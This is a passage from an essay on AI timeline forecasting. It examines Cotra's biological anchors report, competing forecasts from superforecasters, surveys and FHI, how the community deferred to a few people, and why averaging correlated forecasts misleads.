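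Kokotajlo disagreed with Cotra's central number, though. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (an OOM is an order of magnitude), Kokotajlo (2021) imagined that a "Compute Fairy" had made every computer a trillion times faster in 2016, so that DeepMind could have spent 10^35 FLOP on AlphaStar instead of 10^23. He asked whether someone would then have built transformative AI by the end of 2020. The median of Cotra's distribution is roughly 10^35 FLOP, so her answer was in effect 50%.

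Kokotajlo's answer was 90%, or 99% if he did not adjust for other people's views and his own blind spots. He described five projects he thought would probably succeed, including a brain-sized game player trained on 30,000 video games and artificial evolution in a simulated world. He thought a reader who answered 80% should have a median of about 2040, ten years before Cotra's.

Kokotajlo also recalled changing each input he disagreed with in her spreadsheet and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why, if the same method could give 2030 or 2050, he didn't admit that the intuition came first and the inputs afterwards. Kokotajlo thought that playing with the model had changed his intuitions, though he found it hard to be sure. He agreed that people tend to fit models to their intuitions, and said he now embraced this in his own work.

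Merit explains well why forecasters kept the framework, which helped them see where they disagreed. Kokotajlo's question about 10^35 FLOP is one of the clearest disagreements on the subject. But merit is a poor explanation for why others copied the date, since one of the report's greatest admirers thought the date was wrong.

### The other forecasts on offer

Shah's defence depends on how bad the alternatives were. The alternative that looks best today, a set of 2017 forecasts from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was the hardest to use. The forecasts had a middle median of 2034, and Toby Ord, who ran the exercise, thinks they have held up well. But a planner who had seen them would have had eight dates spread over 55 years, with no written argument for preferring one to another.

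MacAskill recalled that in 2017 a couple of leading AI safety researchers were also arguing that AGI would arrive within five years. He thought they had been remarkably insightful about the importance of scaling up existing methods but had expected AGI much too soon. A planner who relied on their forecast would have expected AGI by 2022.

Surveys of AI researchers gathered far more opinions. *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, a later analysis of such surveys, found that the median expert gave full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Automating all work is harder than transforming the economy, so these dates should be later than Cotra's. Respondents may also be unrepresentative. A reader of an AI Impacts survey noted that only 15% of the researchers contacted had responded, and suspected that those unworried about AI were the least likely to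 open it.

The superforecasters of 2022 had the best claim to a track record, but they badly underestimated AI. They forecast that the largest training run of 2024 would cost $35 million, while Cotra had forecast $1 billion for 2025. Although they made their forecast two years after hers and for an earlier date, it was already wrong by July 2023, as Hadshar noted in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*.

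Many of the superforecasters started from current costs and added a modest multiplier, while Cotra asked how much a company would be willing to pay for a transformative model and worked backwards. Her forecast was still more than ten times the cost of the largest known training run in 2023, and she had become less confident of it in 2022. But Alexander later credited her on Astral Codex Ten with more or less predicting the boom in data centres.

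The superforecasters came closer than Cotra to Epoch's estimate of algorithmic progress. They expected the computation needed for a fixed image-recognition task to halve every 1.6 years, while Cotra had assumed 2 to 3.5 years for transformative AI. Epoch's estimate from past data was nine months. With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a median of about 2090 and a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly, they put that chance at 3.75%, using a definition that required world output to grow by more than 15% in a year. They seem to have doubted the model itself as well as its inputs.

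Their answers were also inconsistent. About 26% gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, but about 38% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the questions whose answers are now known. On four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the domain experts 24.6%. For AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. Across all 38 questions, which also covered energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither group's individual forecasters beat an algorithm that extended the current trend.

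Much of Cotra's model also consists of extending trends, so this result counts slightly in its favour. But the algorithm had an advantage because many of the questions were about things that change slowly.

The timelines report gave readers more reasoning they could check than these alternatives did, and it forecast spending better than the superforecasters. Planners who wanted an argument had good reason to choose it, but those who wanted only a date could have gotten a more accurate one at the time from certain people in Oxford.

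### Following people instead of arguments

Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, observed that asking people for their AI timelines had become fashionable, but that few explained how they had arrived at an answer. Clarke suspected that everyone was treating everyone else's answer as an independent opinion, when nearly all the answers came from the same ten or so people.

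In an October 2022 survey suggested by Kokotajlo, 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong named the people they deferred to most on timelines. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke and McCaffary, 2023) reported that the respondent's own judgement and Ajeya Cotra each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky came next.

Clarke and McCaffary grouped Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the answer "Bioanchors" together because their views depended on similar arguments. They gave Kokotajlo his own group, although he says his work built on Cotra's. Some of the people who named themselves may also belong in Cotra's group. One of Clarke's examples of a clear answer is from an imaginary person who spent thirty minutes putting their own numbers into Cotra's framework and got 2030.

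Deference can be sensible, since someone with an hour to spare will usually do better by adopting the view of a careful person who has spent a year on the question. Shah thought that people deferred to Open Philanthropy more because of its reputation for good thinking than because of its money. He thought that many LessWrong users deferred to Yudkowsky for the same reason, and that both groups underestimated how much they deferred.

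One LessWrong reader wrote that even when they seemed to have a view of their own, it owed a great deal to Cotra having said 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo having said five or seven years. They said they would have given both methods less weight if they had been seeing them for the first time.

A commenter on Clarke's post pointed out that, even after hearing the technical argument for a date, a listener may believe it because of who said it and use the argument as an excuse. The argument may also be one-sided, since a person who believes a date may never mention the evidence against it. Another commenter suggested keeping two estimates, one from your own reasoning and one that takes other people's views into account. A commenter on *Broad timelines*, a later forum post, came close to doing this. They gave AI an even chance of automating all AI research within five years and added that deferring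 to other experts didn't lengthen the estimate by much.

The survey is weak evidence of how common deference was. Anyone could answer, and people with views of their own had more reason to respond. Respondents also had to decide for themselves how much they needed to check someone else's view before counting it as their own. A reader suggested treating the results as an answer to "Who do people claim to defer to?"

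One commenter described "anti-deference", in which a community becomes more confident that AGI is near after hearing doubts from a critic it has written off, such as Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who is skeptical that deep learning can lead to AGI. The commenter also worried that effective altruists were ignoring whole fields relevant to timelines, including the history of technology and electrical engineering.

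### Counting one opinion several times

Another commenter on Clarke's post remembered more than a dozen people saying in 2018 that AI would soon pass a certain threshold. When asked why, they said that smart people they trusted believed it. The commenter talked to a couple of those people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis was right, and AI passed the threshold about a year later, but the dozen opinions together were little more evidence than his alone.

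Treating repeated opinions as independent can make a listener overconfident. A listener with no other evidence on a question can combine another person's opinion with their own by multiplying the odds. If the listener starts at even odds and four people independently give odds of 3 to 1, the listener should end at 81 to 1, or nearly 99%. If all four are repeating the same person, the listener should count that person's opinion once and end at 3 to 1, or 75%.

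Averaging dates has the same problem. Suppose that each of n forecasts typically misses by σ years, and that ρ measures how far their errors move together, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. The average of the forecasts then typically misses by

error of the average = σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

If four independent forecasts each typically miss by 10 years, their average misses by about 5. If their errors instead have a correlation of 0.9, the average misses by about 9.6 years, so the other three forecasts add almost nothing to the first. Even an unlimited number of such forecasts would leave an error of about 9.5 years.

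The correlated forecasts also look more trustworthy because they are closer together. Two independent forecasts with 10-year errors would typically differ by about 14 years, while two with a correlation of 0.9 would differ by only 4.5. An observer who sees four dates close together may conclude that the question is nearly settled, when the dates agree because they share a mistake. Clarke worried about this kind of overconfidence.

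Nobody has measured the correlation between published AI forecasts, so 0.9 is only an illustrative value. But Cotra's original date, Karnofsky's adjustment of it, and the opinion of someone who defers to either of them are close to a single estimate. Cotra's assumption that algorithms would improve slowly would have made all three too late, and averaging them could not have revealed the error.

Combining forecasts works when people start with different views. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Discussion can undo some of this benefit. The tournament's experts initially forecast much higher spending on AI training than the superforecasters did. After the groups exchanged arguments, the experts lowered their forecasts and the superforecasters raised theirs a little. One reader of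 the results thought the experts' initial forecasts were already too low and their revised ones were much worse.

### A conclusion that wouldn't shock anyone

In 2026 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied to Alexander's article, which had blamed Cotra's late date on one bad input. Ngo suggested that "social pressures and vibes" might have largely determined the answer beforehand. If Cotra had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, she might have adjusted some other input until the date sounded reasonable again. He thought similar pressure might explain Carlsmith's 5%. He was accusing them only of the motivated reasoning that most people do most of the time, not of deliberate deceit.

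Ngo's evidence was that both authors later revised their estimates in the direction opinion was moving. He acknowledged that both did so before the release of ChatGPT, which moved opinion most.

Alexander replied that he had considered the idea and come to believe it less, because Cotra had only one study of algorithmic progress to work from. That isn't quite right. She also knew of the 2013 survey of six fields but chose not to examine it in detail, partly because it mostly predated deep learning. The survey would not have corrected her forecast, though, since Christiano's reading of it implied slightly slower progress.

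Ngo answered that algorithmic progress wasn't the only input Cotra could have changed. Her 2022 revision had reached an earlier date without directly raising that rate. He was right that the model could be adjusted in other ways, because it gives about 2030 with Kokotajlo's inputs and 2090 with the superforecasters'. This shows that Cotra could have steered the model towards an acceptable date, but it isn't evidence that she did.

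It is also unclear whether the pressure pushed forecasts earlier or later. One commenter had assumed that forecasters put AGI too early because they hope to live to see it, but now thought the bias went the other way. In 2020 most people thought AGI was remote, while many around Cotra expected it fairly soon, and her median of 2050 fell between the two. An author could have reached such a date either by bending to opinion or by weighing the evidence honestly.

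Ngo acknowledged that his hypothesis was worryingly hard to test, but thought this kind of suspicion was more reasonable for work done inside a large funder than for independent work. Another commenter objected that speculating about forecasters' motives, instead of looking at their arguments and track records, is easy to justify and actively misleading.

The same pressure could have acted on the people who reused the estimates. One forum user argued that people around Open Philanthropy would fall into line on a question without being asked, much as people compliment a dictator's clothes. Someone who had been there in 2022 called this very wrong. Ngo argued more generally, in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, that rationalists and effective altruists avoid thinking about how incentives and power distort their own judgement. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* adds that caring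 about truth gives some resistance to this but no immunity, because believing one is already right is still more comfortable. This applies to the reports' critics as well.

If people used 2050 because it was a respectable date, they would have dropped it once earlier dates became respectable, and by 2025 many had. But evidence for earlier dates was accumulating over the same years, so people who cared only about accuracy would have changed their minds at about the same time.

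### What length and graphs bought

Yudkowsky thought that readers trusted the timelines report partly because it looked like serious work. He told an old story about a retired engineer who comes back to fix a failing machine, walks around it for an hour, makes one chalk mark and charges $500, itemised as $5 for the mark and $495 for knowing where to put it.

In his view, a bureaucracy that orders a 169-page report with equations and graphs has paid for a small part of what makes a forecast valuable. He thought it would tend to give the job to someone who sincerely reaches a conclusion that doesn't shock it. He also thought the knowledge that makes a forecast correct is mostly tacit, and that a dialogue like his own might convey it better. He wanted readers to ignore length and judge only whether each step was valid and whether the answer turned out to be right.

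Layout affected which parts of the reports were easy to copy. Cotra's footnotes mentioned that advisers she respected had shorter timelines than hers, and Carlsmith put his low and high estimates in a footnote, so anyone who took only the headline figures missed both. But length and graphs can't fully explain the reuse. Davidson's takeoff report also had equations, graphs and an interactive model, and most people kept citing Cotra's later date.

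Yudkowsky's dialogue also gave planners much less to reuse. He told Cotra, in effect, that neither of them knew the date, that her premises were false and that, if he had to name a direction, her timelines were too long. One commenter inferred a median of 2028 to 2030 from Yudkowsky's even-odds bet in 2017 that AI would kill everyone by 2030 and his remark on Twitter in December 2022. Both were partly jokes, and the commenter didn't think people should get credit for making joking predictions instead of writing 100-page reports. Yudkowsky answered that saying "I don't know" is better than saying a lot of wrong things.

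That is true of accuracy, but someone who has to fill in a date can't use it. Cotra's spreadsheet at least let Kokotajlo find the number he disagreed with and see how changing it affected the forecast.

Cotra could have written a useful report without giving a date. A commenter on LessWrong recalled having to estimate, in 2015, the size of the market for carbon-fibre car parts ten years later. Reasonable assumptions gave answers more than a thousandfold apart, so the commenter's report gave no estimate, explained why, and offered a flowchart of what might happen and how to respond. The commenter thought Cotra's exercise had some value in private, but that publishing an estimate with so many caveats was a mistake. If she had left out her overall median and given only her scenarios, with medians from 2040 to 2090, fewer people would have quoted her, and those who did would have quoted the uncertainty.

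The report was easy to find and cite. Posts linking to Cotra's announcement on LessWrong date from December 2020 to at least November 2025, and include policy proposals and a staff member's farewell to Open Philanthropy. People can link to a report without checking it, so these links are better evidence that it was easy to find than that people agreed with it.

Criticism could be harder to find. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum described Jennifer Lin's review of the timelines report as "incredible" and asked whether anyone had posted it separately there or on LessWrong. Lin replied that this had been the plan, but a companion piece was behind schedule.
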